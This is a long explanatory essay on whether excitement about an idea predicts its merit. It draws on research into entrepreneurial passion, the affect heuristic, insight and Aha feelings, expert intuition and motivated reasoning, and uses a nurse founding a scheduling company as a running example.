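# Does excitement about an idea predict its quality? Motivated reasoning, Goodhart effects and ways to check

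## What it means for excitement to predict the merit of an idea

People often feel excited about a plan before they know much about how it will turn out. Many take the excitement as a sign that the plan is good, and they leave jobs, spend savings or drop other work because of it. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on psychology (what causes the excitement) and partly on statistics (how often it accompanies ideas that later succeed). Researchers have studied parts of this problem under names such as insight, confidence, optimism and entrepreneurial passion.

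Suppose a nurse has an idea for a company that sells shift-scheduling software to hospitals. She has built nothing and spoken to no customers, but she is so excited that she can't sleep. If one in ten comparable ideas would make a good business, she should put her chances at 10% before taking her excitement into account. How far the excitement should move that figure depends as much on how she feels about her bad ideas as on how she feels about her good ones.

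### Excitement, displayed enthusiasm and optimism

Excitement is the feeling a person has about an idea before anyone knows its results. Displayed enthusiasm is the excitement other people see, for example in a pitch to investors, and it may differ from what the person feels. Optimism is a belief that the odds are good, and researchers measure it as a forecast. The nurse could be thrilled by a company that she gives a one-in-fifty chance of success, or bored by a laundry franchise that she is sure will succeed.

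An idea's merit is how well it would turn out if someone competent carried it out, judged by a stated measure such as revenue, citations or audience response. The competence condition matters because excitement can also make people work harder. A venture may then do well because of the founder's effort, which would not show that the founder had picked a better idea.

Studies of founders seldom measure excitement about a particular idea. They usually measure "passion" instead. *Measuring entrepreneurial passion* (Cardon, Gregoire and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard questionnaire, which covers intense positive feelings toward inventing, founding and developing. A high score shows that someone loves starting companies, but not whether she prefers one idea to another. Passion in this sense also includes how central the activity is to a person's identity, which observers cannot easily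 assess (Cardon et al., 2016).

Other studies measure the passion that investors perceive, which may be a poor guide to what founders feel. Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009), in *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, asked how much venture capitalists' perceptions of passion influence their decisions to invest. Lucas, Kerrick and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating entrepreneurial passion*, had 40 student entrepreneurs fill in a passion questionnaire a few days before a pitch competition, then had 16 experienced investors and entrepreneurs rate and rank them from two-minute clips of their pitches. The rank correlation between reported and perceived passion was 0.256, which was not statistically significant. For nearly half the students, the two measures differed by at least two grades on a five-grade scale. In the worst mismatches, the raters had judged passion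 by speaking skill. One took a student's hands in his pockets as "hiding a little bit from the audience." With only 40 students, a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.5 would fit the result. Even if there is a moderate link, findings about how passionate founders appear should not be treated as findings about how excited they are.

The word "optimism" can also cause confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Despite its title, *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019), by Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, does not measure enthusiasm. It uses an annual British survey of the same people and defines optimism as the earnings a person forecast minus the earnings that followed. An optimist is therefore someone whose forecast was too high, but a person whose income fell through bad luck will also look like one that year. Dawson and colleagues allow for this in their model. They note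 that psychologists typically use the word for an upbeat attitude or a belief that good things will happen, which for some people is accurate.

### Ranking ideas well and overrating all of them

A judgement about ideas can be good in two ways. One is discrimination, which is how well it ranks better ideas above worse ones. Suppose the nurse has three ideas whose true chances of success are 20%, 10% and 2%, and she estimates them at 90%, 70% and 40%. She ranks them correctly, but every estimate is far too high. Her ranking is good enough for choosing which idea to spend her evenings on, but her estimates would mislead her badly if she were deciding whether to resign from the hospital.

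Calibration is how closely stated chances of success match actual rates of success. A colleague of hers gives each of his fifty ideas a 10% chance, and five of them work. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help him choose among the ideas because they are all the same.

Psychologists meet the same distinction when they ask people how sure they are of their test answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "sensitivity" and miscalibration "bias", and warn that researchers often conflate them. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes the two, so someone too modest to report high confidence in anything will show no correlation, however well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. One remedy is to plot how often a person is confident when right against how often she is confident when wrong, at every cut-off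 on the confidence scale. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 for someone who always can.

Excitement can discriminate, since a person may feel more of it about better ideas. Calibration applies only when the person turns that excitement into a forecast, because the feeling itself doesn't specify a probability.

### How much the feeling can raise the odds

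Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. If 100 out of 1,000 ideas like the nurse's are good, and she is excited by 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, she will be excited about 80 good ideas and 360 bad ones. Of these 440 exciting ideas, 80 are good, so knowing that an idea excites her raises the probability that it is good from 10% to about 18%.

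Now suppose she is easier to excite, and 70% of bad ideas excite her too. She will be excited about 630 bad ideas along with the 80 good ones, so the chance that an idea is good, given that it excites her, rises only to about 11%. Her feelings about good ideas are the same in both cases.

In terms of odds the rule is short:

odds after excitement = odds before × (share of good ideas that excite ÷ share of bad ideas that excite)

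A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 80% to 40% doubles those odds to 2 to 9, which is a chance of 2 in 11. The table adds two other invented people with the same 10% starting chance.

| Good ideas that excite | Bad ideas that excite | Ratio | Chance of merit if excited | Chance of merit if not excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 11% | 7% |
| 80% | 8% | 10.0 | 53% | 2% |
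| 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 36% | 9% |

If an idea has a 10% chance of being good to begin with, the ratio has to exceed nine for excitement to make it more likely good than bad. The result also depends on the starting chance, since a ratio of two raises a 1% chance to only 2% but a 50% chance to 67%. In the first row, a lack of excitement is also informative, because it cuts the chance that the idea is good by more than half.

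The calculation doesn't use the strength of the feeling. Someone who is excited by every idea learns nothing about an idea's merit from being excited. The person in the last row is seldom excited, so even mild excitement from her is better evidence than intense excitement from the person in the second row. Strength would matter only if, for the same person, intense excitement favoured good ideas by a larger ratio than mild excitement does. That is possible, but it needs evidence.

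The figure people are least likely to know about themselves is the share of bad ideas that excite them. A founder remembers the exciting idea that worked, but she never tested the exciting ideas she dropped after a week, so she cannot count how many were bad.

### Four premises

The step from "this idea excites me" to "this idea is probably better than most" rests on four premises:

1. The feeling responds to features of the idea, and not just to the person's mood, sleep or company.
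2. Those features go with success in the field in question.
3. The person's wish for the idea to be good has not raised the feeling or bent the evidence.
4. Choosing the idea because of the feeling has not broken the link between the two.

The nurse's excitement could plausibly be a response to something real, since she has spent years with bad rosters and knows what a better one would be worth to the staff. But the company's success may depend on how hospitals buy software and how long they take to pay, and her excitement need not reflect either. It would then track a real feature of the idea that has little to do with sales.

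In some fields, ideas may have almost no features that could guide a person's feeling about their merit. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case in the laboratory, where people who answer at chance level are right only by luck and can't tell by introspection which of their answers are correct. Similarly, if success in some market were mostly luck, even an experienced person's excitement could not predict it.

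Wanting an idea to be good makes excitement a worse predictor of merit because more bad ideas become exciting. If she wants to escape her job, almost any company she thinks of will look attractive, and the share of bad ideas that excite her may rise from 40% to 70%. This is part of a wider habit that psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. It also leads to double counting. If excitement has raised her estimate of the market, the large estimate and the excitement are not two independent reasons to go ahead.

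The premise about choosing can fail even for someone with no such wish. If a person has fifty ideas and pursues the most exciting one, part of that excitement is likely to be error, because they have selected an extreme score on an imperfect measure. Other people may also learn to shape ideas to be exciting. Both are Goodhart effects, in which the link between a proxy and a goal weakens once people choose or change things to score well on the proxy.

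### Advice to follow the feeling, and a warning

Paul Graham, an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues for trusting excitement. *How to Do Great Work* (Graham, 2023) describes an "excited curiosity" that is both "the engine and the rudder of great work", meaning that it drives people to work and shows them what to work on. Only the second role concerns merit. Graham argues that a good new idea has to seem bad to most people, or someone would already have explored it, so common opinion cannot identify it. Among ideas that look crazy, he writes, the good ones "tend to be exciting" and to have many implications, while the merely bad ones are usually depressing. In the terms of the table, this amounts to claiming that few bad ideas excite people. Excitement about a product might also go with its success, he adds, because people who build what they themselves want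 will probably find that their friends want it too.

Graham concedes that nobody can recognise such ideas with certainty, and he says the excited person must know enough to say precisely what everyone else is overlooking. Someone who can say only that "they don't get it" is starting to sound like a crank. Much of the reason to trust the idea comes from meeting this condition, because a precise account of what others have missed is itself evidence that a sceptic can check without sharing the excitement.

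However, he asks what the techniques for doing great work in many fields have in common, so he looks mainly at people who succeeded. That can show that excitement is common among people with good ideas, but not how many people felt the same about ideas that came to nothing, and the ratio can't be calculated without that number. His advice is safer than this suggests, because he also tells readers to start lots of small things and expect many of them to fail, and a ratio slightly above one may be enough for choosing a weekend's experiment.

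Jeremy Utley, who teaches innovation at Stanford, gives similar advice for picking a few ideas to try from a large pile. In *Trust Your Ahameter*, he calls the usual criteria of feasibility, viability and desirability too clinical and suggests that people ask whether they are excited about trying an idea: "If so, you should try it!" In support, he cites a study of insight, the sudden "Aha!" that can come with a solution. The study reported that the feeling predicts objective performance and that its intensity adds further information. Solving a set problem is quite different from choosing a company, so the study supports his advice only if its finding also applies to such choices.

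Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, gave the opposite warning in two essays of 2007. One of them, *The Affect Heuristic*, describes how people use a general good or bad feeling as a shortcut in judgement. It cites an experiment by Finucane and colleagues on nuclear reactors, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Time pressure greatly strengthened this inverse relationship between perceived benefits and risks. Ganzach found something similar among financial analysts. They expected higher returns from riskier stocks when the stocks were familiar, as standard theory predicts, but tended to judge unfamiliar stocks as good on both risk and return or bad on both. If founders are like these analysts, excitement about an unfamiliar market will lead them to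 see both large demand and weak competitors, and they will mistake these impressions for separate findings. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar stocks also lends some support to Graham's demand for expertise.

The other essay, Yudkowsky's *Affective Death Spirals*, describes a feedback loop. A person who loves an idea uses it to explain more and more events, takes each explanation as confirmation, feels better about the idea and looks for further uses. The essay compares this, as a metaphor, to a nuclear chain reaction. Weak feelings die out because each round of good feeling produces less than one further round, but an intense feeling can sustain itself. The essay's examples are political systems, great leaders and miracle tonics, and it reports no measurements of the loop. According to a summary of his follow-up, *Resist the Happy Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recommends splitting a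 great idea into parts and thinking about the specific causal chain instead of the feelings. He advises against continuing to look for faults until the happiness is gone.

Utley and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about intensity. If the finding about insight also holds for plans, the idea that excites someone most is the most likely to be good. But if strong feelings intensify themselves, the strongest excitement depends least on the idea that set it off. Both could be right about different cases. Excitement has no time to build on itself when someone has a sudden insight into a problem, but it can when a founder spends six months telling friends about her company.

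## When a feeling about an idea carries information

Yudkowsky's warning comes from experiments on how liking something affects people's judgement of it, and Utley's advice from experiments on insight. Both rest on the idea, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed in the early 1980s, that people use their feelings as information. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (2023), by Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, gives the example of hunger, which indicates that the body needs food. Similarly, someone facing a complicated plan can treat her feeling about it as a quick summary of everything she knows.

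However, people can mistake the cause of a feeling. If the nurse has slept well and the sun is out, she may feel wonderful when she considers her scheduling company and conclude that the company is the reason. The premise that her feeling responds to the idea would then be false.

### Liking something makes it seem safer

The risks and benefits of technologies tend to rise together or be unrelated, since few people would keep a technology that was both dangerous and useless, but people usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that this pattern was linked to a person's general feeling about the technology. Finucane and colleagues then ran the experiment on reactors, gas and preservatives that Yudkowsky describes, reported in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). They attributed the result to the affect heuristic,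 in which people use one overall feeling to judge both risk and benefit.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Participants rated the risks and benefits of the three technologies on ten-point scales before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits. Those who read that the benefits were high lowered their risk ratings by about 0.6 points. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, and those who read that the risks were low raised their benefit ratings by about 0.7.

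The fourth group did not fit the pattern. People who read that the benefits were low rated the benefits lower, but they did not rate the risks any higher. The study did not test business plans, but if they work the same way, a founder who hears that demand is large will also worry less about what could go wrong, while hearing that demand is small may not make her worry more.

It is less clear that feelings cause the effect. Neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that the text changed participants' feelings before they gave the second rating. As Efendic and colleagues point out, participants may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The evidence on mood is also mixed. In the American half of the sample, the inverse link was stronger among people in a pleasant mood, whereas an earlier experiment had found that a bad mood strengthened it. The effect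 on judgement has mostly replicated, but feeling is still only a plausible explanation for it.

### The Eureka heuristic

Research on insight gives more support to trusting a feeling. Much of it uses puzzles such as finding the word that goes with *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*. The answer, *cheese*, often arrives suddenly, with pleasure and a sense of certainty. In *The Phenomenology of Truth*, Laukkonen (2018) proposed that people use this Aha feeling to decide which of their ideas to trust. Laukkonen and colleagues later set out the full proposal and called it the Eureka heuristic.

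Someone looks at the three words and no answer comes. Without her awareness, her mind keeps trying associations until one connects all three. It then estimates how reliable that connection is, given everything else she has learned. She feels this estimate as the Aha, which should be stronger when the fit is better. The feeling draws her attention to *cheese* and makes her confident enough to say it without testing other candidates. She needs such a signal because she can't check the steps that produced the answer the way she could check a written sum.

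There is some direct evidence for the hidden work. People solving anagrams can say very little about a solution until they have all of it. The experiment in *Where Does Eureka Come From?* gave people hints they could not report having received. After a true hint, the odds that they would describe a correct solution as an insight were 1.87 times as high as without one. The final steps are more speculative. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that dopamine carries the estimate of reliability, but also say the neuroscience of insight is in its infancy.

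In Topolinski and Reber's rival account, the Aha is a reaction to a sudden increase in how easily the mind handles the problem. Laukkonen and colleagues object that solving a problem step by step also makes it easy, so on this account it should produce an Aha too.

If the Eureka heuristic is right, the feeling measures how well an idea fits what the person already believes, so it will be a good guide to the truth when those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the nurse wrongly thinks that ward managers control their own software budgets. A product to sell to ward managers would fit that belief perfectly, and she could have a strong, sincere Aha about it even though the company would have no customers.

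### How often Aha answers are right

When people solve puzzles, a feeling of insight is usually a good sign that the answer is right. Salvi and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments with word puzzles, anagrams, picture puzzles and degraded images. Laukkonen and colleagues report that people in these experiments who had an insight were right 92% of the time. Danek and colleagues asked people to work out how magic tricks were done, and found that solutions that came with an Aha feeling were also more accurate than those that didn't.

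How often insights are right depends heavily on the puzzle. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from about 430 people on three types of puzzle. On puzzles like the one about cheese, 63% of answers found by insight were right, compared with 38% of those found by analysis. On TriBond puzzles, which are harder, the figures were 38% and 19%. Insight answers to TriBond puzzles were therefore twice as likely to be right, so the feeling was a good sign of which answers were more likely to be correct. But most of them were still wrong, and anyone who took the feeling to mean "this is right" would have been far too confident.

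Part of the gap may arise because people reasoning step by step under time pressure often have to guess before they finish, as *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* explains, and these guesses lower the score for analysis. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Aha feelings were associated with correct answers across several kinds of problem, but the study could not separate the effect of the feeling from that of the solving method. Also, if someone has an Aha, sees a moment later that her answer is wrong and then reports no Aha, the feeling will look more accurate than it was.

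Laukkonen and colleagues addressed this last problem with a dynamometer, a device that measures grip strength. Sixty students worked on ten riddles that tend to produce insights, ten word puzzles and ten problems that called for step-by-step reasoning. They squeezed harder as they felt closer to an answer and gave a full-strength squeeze when they had an Aha. Answers that came with such a squeeze were more often right, and each extra point of intensity on a 12-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. The students also squeezed harder for more intense Ahas, although nobody had asked them to. On the step-by-step problems, however, an Aha did not predict accuracy.

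On the riddles and word puzzles, the more steadily a student's grip tightened to show a growing sense of progress, the more likely the answer that followed was to be wrong. Perhaps the student was making progress on a wrong approach. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

These results concern the Aha feeling, and a different measure of insight might give different results. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, compared people's reports of insight with a measure of how suddenly the solution came. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.08 from one problem to the next.

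### Aha feelings from the wrong source

Other experiments have produced the feeling artificially. In one, people rated the truth of statements with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Those who unscrambled the word rated the statement as truer than those who ran out of time and saw the answer. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram gave people an Aha, and it appeared for both true and false statements. Solving an anagram is no evidence about metals, so people must have attributed the feeling from the anagram to the statement. Laukkonen and colleagues describe three further experiments, with more than 4,000 people, in which irrelevant Ahas increased belief in claims such as "free will is a powerful illusion".

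Grimmer and colleagues induced false insights, or Aha moments about wrong answers, by showing people a list of related words and then an anagram that looked as if it belonged with the list but did not. People had far more false insights with such a list than without one, and the finding has held up in further experiments. The Eureka heuristic predicts this, because the list changes what a new idea has to fit. A founder who has spent a month reading about successful software companies may be in a similar position when she has a software idea of her own.

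Cannabis and psilocybin also lead people to rate their own ideas as better or more novel without improving the ideas. The philosopher and psychologist William James reported an extreme case. Inhaling nitrous oxide gave him a "tremendously exciting sense of an intense metaphysical illumination", in which he seemed to see how everything was logically connected. He wrote down what he thought he had understood, but once sober he found "a few disjointed words and phrases".

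Laukkonen and colleagues allow that James may have had a real insight that he couldn't put into words. The simpler explanation is that he felt completely convinced of an idea that had almost no content. He could not have discovered this under the gas by examining the feeling, because it was as strong as any feeling of discovery could be. He found out because he had written his thoughts down and reread them in a different state.

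### Problems with many acceptable answers

Most of the favourable evidence comes from problems with one right answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) asked whether an Aha is as informative when a problem has many acceptable answers. They began with diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had kept for two weeks. Every evening, the participants reported their most creative idea of the day, said whether it had felt like an Aha and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

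| Ideas | Average rating at the time | Average rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers first rated their Aha ideas 1.12 points above their other ideas, but six months later the gap had shrunk by about three quarters, to 0.26. For the physicists' Aha ideas, the gap shrank only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues see this as a difference between open-ended work and work with definite solutions. But the writers were also about fifteen years older on average, and the two professions differ in many other ways. No outsider judged the ideas, so the writers may have had better judgement after six months, or they may just have lost enthusiasm for ideas they had never used. Their Aha ideas also had the highest ratings to begin with, so some fall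 was likely on a second rating.

The second study did use outside judges. A hundred people recruited online solved word puzzles and thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10, and two judges scored the creativity of the uses. For the average participant, strength of insight had a correlation of 0.59 with solving the puzzles correctly but only 0.16 with the judges' scores. It therefore accounted for 35% of the variation in puzzle results and 3% in creativity scores.

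On the open-ended task, judges rated ideas slightly higher when they had come with a stronger feeling of insight, which McGuinness and colleagues had not predicted. Each extra point of insight went with an increase of 0.08 in the judges' rating of an idea, but 0.27 in the person's own rating, on scales that both went up to five. People who had stronger insights in general also thought more highly of their ideas, but the judges saw no clear difference between their ideas and other people's.

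The contrast between the two tasks is probably somewhat exaggerated. On the puzzles, people who were stuck had to write down a best guess, and people who know they are guessing will report no insight and will usually be wrong. This makes the feeling look more informative than it would among answers people believed. Error in the judges' scores also weakens any correlation with them, but the two judges agreed fairly well, and a standard correction for their disagreement would raise the correlation only from 0.16 to about 0.17.

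### Two conditions for trusting intuition

An older debate about experts helps explain why the same feeling is a good guide in one task and a poor one in another. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition was impressively good. When they tried to work out where they disagreed, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases.

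A feeling about an idea can carry information only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice with good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a wide consensus that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions like these.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They see many sick babies, and in each case they soon learn whether their judgment was right. Researchers found that some could tell a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but detailed interviews about particular cases brought out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

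Share prices fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political forecasts fail it too. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. In some environments, people even learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and examined their tongues to check. His intuitions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

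A person's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that no subjective marker separates correct intuitions from those that come from an unreliable shortcut.

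The Aha was such a marker in the puzzle experiments, but Kahneman and Klein count this kind of word puzzle as a highly regular environment, because speakers of a language share the associations that determine the answer. In such a task, a stronger feeling can point to a better answer. A person still can't tell from the feeling whether she is in such a task, as the experience of James and Kahneman suggests. To find out, she has to look at the environment and at her own history of learning in it.

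| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | Has the person had practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a word puzzle | Yes, in the shared associations between words | Yes, a lifetime of using the language |
| A strong player's chess move | Yes, because the rules are fixed and patterns recur | Yes, years of games with clear results |
| Choice of research project | Some, more about whether the work is feasible than about its importance | A little, from a few projects that each take years |
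| Choice of a first company | Perhaps a few | None as a founder |

A chess master may know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns by sight, and a promising move comes to mind almost at once. Strong players still work through what would happen next. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one course of action, but they too imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. For these experts, the feeling determines which option they examine first.

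The entries for research and companies are rough because a person's expertise is usually uneven. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors, who may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. An experienced chemist may have a good sense of whether a reaction will work, because she has tried hundreds and seen the results the same week. But she has had far fewer chances to learn which finished projects other chemists will find important.

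The nurse's judgement of her company is similarly uneven. Her sense of which rosters will work meets both conditions, because she has always found out within days which ones left a ward short of staff. She has had no such practice judging what hospitals will buy.

### From puzzles to plans

Someone who thinks of *cheese* can test it against all three words in a second, using only what she already remembers. The nurse can't test her idea for a company this way, because its quality depends on budgets she hasn't seen, competitors she hasn't heard of, and perhaps a change in the law that nobody has proposed yet. She can only check the plan against what she knows now. Even the creative uses for a brick were easier to assess, since the judges could see the whole of each idea at once.

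Puzzle answers are also more likely to be right to begin with than company ideas are to be good. Suppose that half the answers in an experiment are right, and that 92% of those with an Aha are right. The odds rule given earlier then implies that right answers are 11.5 times as likely as wrong ones to come with an Aha. If the feeling were just as informative about companies, and one company idea in ten were good, an Aha would raise the chance that an idea is good from 10% to 56%. With one good idea in a hundred, it would raise the chance from 1% to about 10%. So the 92% figure would not apply to companies even if the feeling were as informative about them as it is about puzzles, and the brick results suggest that it is much less informative.

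The feeling is hard to make more accurate because results arrive slowly. Someone can solve thirty word puzzles in an afternoon and learn at once which answers were right. A founder may start three companies in her career, wait years for each result, and still not know whether one failed because of a bad idea, her own bad management or a recession. Meanwhile, quicker feedback, such as encouragement from friends, may teach her what makes an idea pleasant to talk about.

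The experiments also measured a different feeling, a reaction to an answer that had just appeared. Excitement about a company can last for months and need not begin with an insight. None of these studies tested whether this lasting excitement predicts anything.

But a plan can contain smaller problems that resemble puzzles. If the nurse suddenly sees how to build a roster that gives everyone two nights' rest after a run of night shifts, the insight research gives her some reason to think she is right. She can also check the idea against last month's rosters that evening.

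## How wanting an idea to be good distorts the case for it

The nurse can test a new roster in an evening, but evidence about her company will take months to arrive, and she will be hoping for good news throughout. She may want the company to succeed because she is tired of night shifts or has already told her family that she is starting a business. The third premise behind trusting her excitement is that this wish has neither increased it nor distorted the evidence.

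### Reasoning towards a conclusion

Much of the research on motivated reasoning builds on a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. A founder usually has both, since she wants to know whether hospitals will buy her software and also hopes they will.

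In Kunda's account, a person's goal affects which beliefs and rules of inference they bring to a problem. Suppose the nurse wants to conclude that hospitals will buy. She searches her memory for support and recalls a manager who complained about rosters, but not the one who mentioned a spending freeze. From this she builds a theory, perhaps that hospitals short of staff will pay for anything that saves nursing hours. Each step is reasonable, so she feels that she has followed the evidence. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought other facts to mind, possibly enough to justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from earlier researchers.

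On this account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. If every hospital in the region had just signed a ten-year contract with a competitor, the nurse would probably give up, however much she wanted the company. Wishes should therefore distort judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous, as most of a founder's evidence about an untried company is. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that motivated reasoning seems most common when evidence is ambiguous.

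Some people are aware of their bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people felt justified in believing morally desirable claims even when they thought they lacked evidence for them. A founder who believes her software will save patients' lives may feel the same way, so pointing out the missing evidence might not trouble her much.

Accuracy goals can reduce bias. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if people were told before they saw the information that they would have to justify themselves; telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. So the nurse might gain something by promising, before her first conversation with a hospital, to explain her judgement to a sceptical colleague, and much less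 by promising it after her tenth.

### "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described motivated reasoning as using two standards of evidence. When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for some support, which they can find for nearly any claim. When they dislike one, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a flaw, which they can find in nearly any evidence.

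Suppose the nurse tries her software on one ward for a month. If overtime falls, she can believe the result. If it rises, she may point out that one ward is a small sample and that half the staff had flu. Both criticisms would have applied equally to a fall in overtime, but then she would have had no reason to think of them.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested the idea with a well-known logic puzzle. In its original form, a person sees four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She has to say which cards she must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 20% of people get it right, and most of the others overlook the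 7.

In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, designed so that nearly everyone scored clearly high or clearly low. The students then tested a rule about a group of monks and rabbis. The experimenters randomly assigned each student either the rule that everyone in the group with highly changeable emotions had died early or the rule that everyone with stable emotions had. Some students therefore got a rule that implied their own early death, while others got one that implied it for other people. To test the rule, each student chose two of four cards, marked "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". Of the 24 students whose rule implied their own early death, 11 chose the right pair (46%), compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

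In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers" and could choose as many cards as they liked. Of the 31 students whose stereotype was negative and about their own group, 16 (52%) chose correctly, compared with 8 of the other 49 (16%). Familiarity with the group can't explain the difference, because students did no better than others when the stereotype about their own group was flattering.

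Students who liked a rule did about as badly as students who had no stake in it. Only 14 people tested a flattering rule about themselves, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the results suggest that most people don't look for disconfirming cases unless they have a reason to want them. If that also holds for plans, the nurse's excitement may not make her a worse critic than an indifferent friend, but both would be much worse critics than a rival who hoped the plan was bad.

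Other evidence on selective search is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people remembered information that suited their preferences only slightly better than other information. Another meta-analysis found that people generally prefer to read or hear information they agree with, though the strength of this preference varied widely. People may also seek out unwelcome evidence to prepare a reply, so a founder who has read every critical review of her market has not necessarily considered the criticism fairly.

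### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on how people weigh evidence they dislike. From a class survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates, they chose 24 who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, the student saw the result, read a description of the method with criticisms and replies, and then rated how well the researchers had carried it out, from −8 to 8.

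| Students | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of capital punishment | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents of capital punishment | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the gap did not come from one method being better. Students faulted the study they disagreed with for reasons such as a small sample or not controlling for other variables. These are sound statistical criteria, but the students applied them according to whether they agreed with the result.

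After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further towards capital punishment and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The experiment became famous for this finding that mixed evidence pushes people further apart, but the finding has held up less well than the biased ratings. The shifts were the students' own estimates, not a comparison of their attitudes measured before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. When later researchers repeated the experiment and randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

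Even in the 1979 experiment, the first result swayed every student who had seen nothing else, whatever their view. Their attitudes diverged after they read the criticisms. Kunda infers that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and accept it if they can't. She also notes that the experimenters supplied the criticisms, so the experiment doesn't show that the students would have thought of them on their own.

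A later experiment by Sherman and Kunda filled that gap. People read a detailed report that caffeine either worsened or slowed a serious disease, and then listed the strengths of the research themselves. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine worsened the disease, and light drinkers who read that caffeine slowed it, listed fewer strengths than people the result did not threaten. They still rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker parts, so they could still discriminate, in the sense used earlier, although all their ratings were lower. A founder may likewise be able to tell which of two objections to her plan is more serious, and yet underrate both.

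### Stopping when the answer pleases

A person can also bias a conclusion by choosing when to stop collecting evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. For some, green meant they had the deficiency, and for others it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary, which Decision Science News reprinted, people hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

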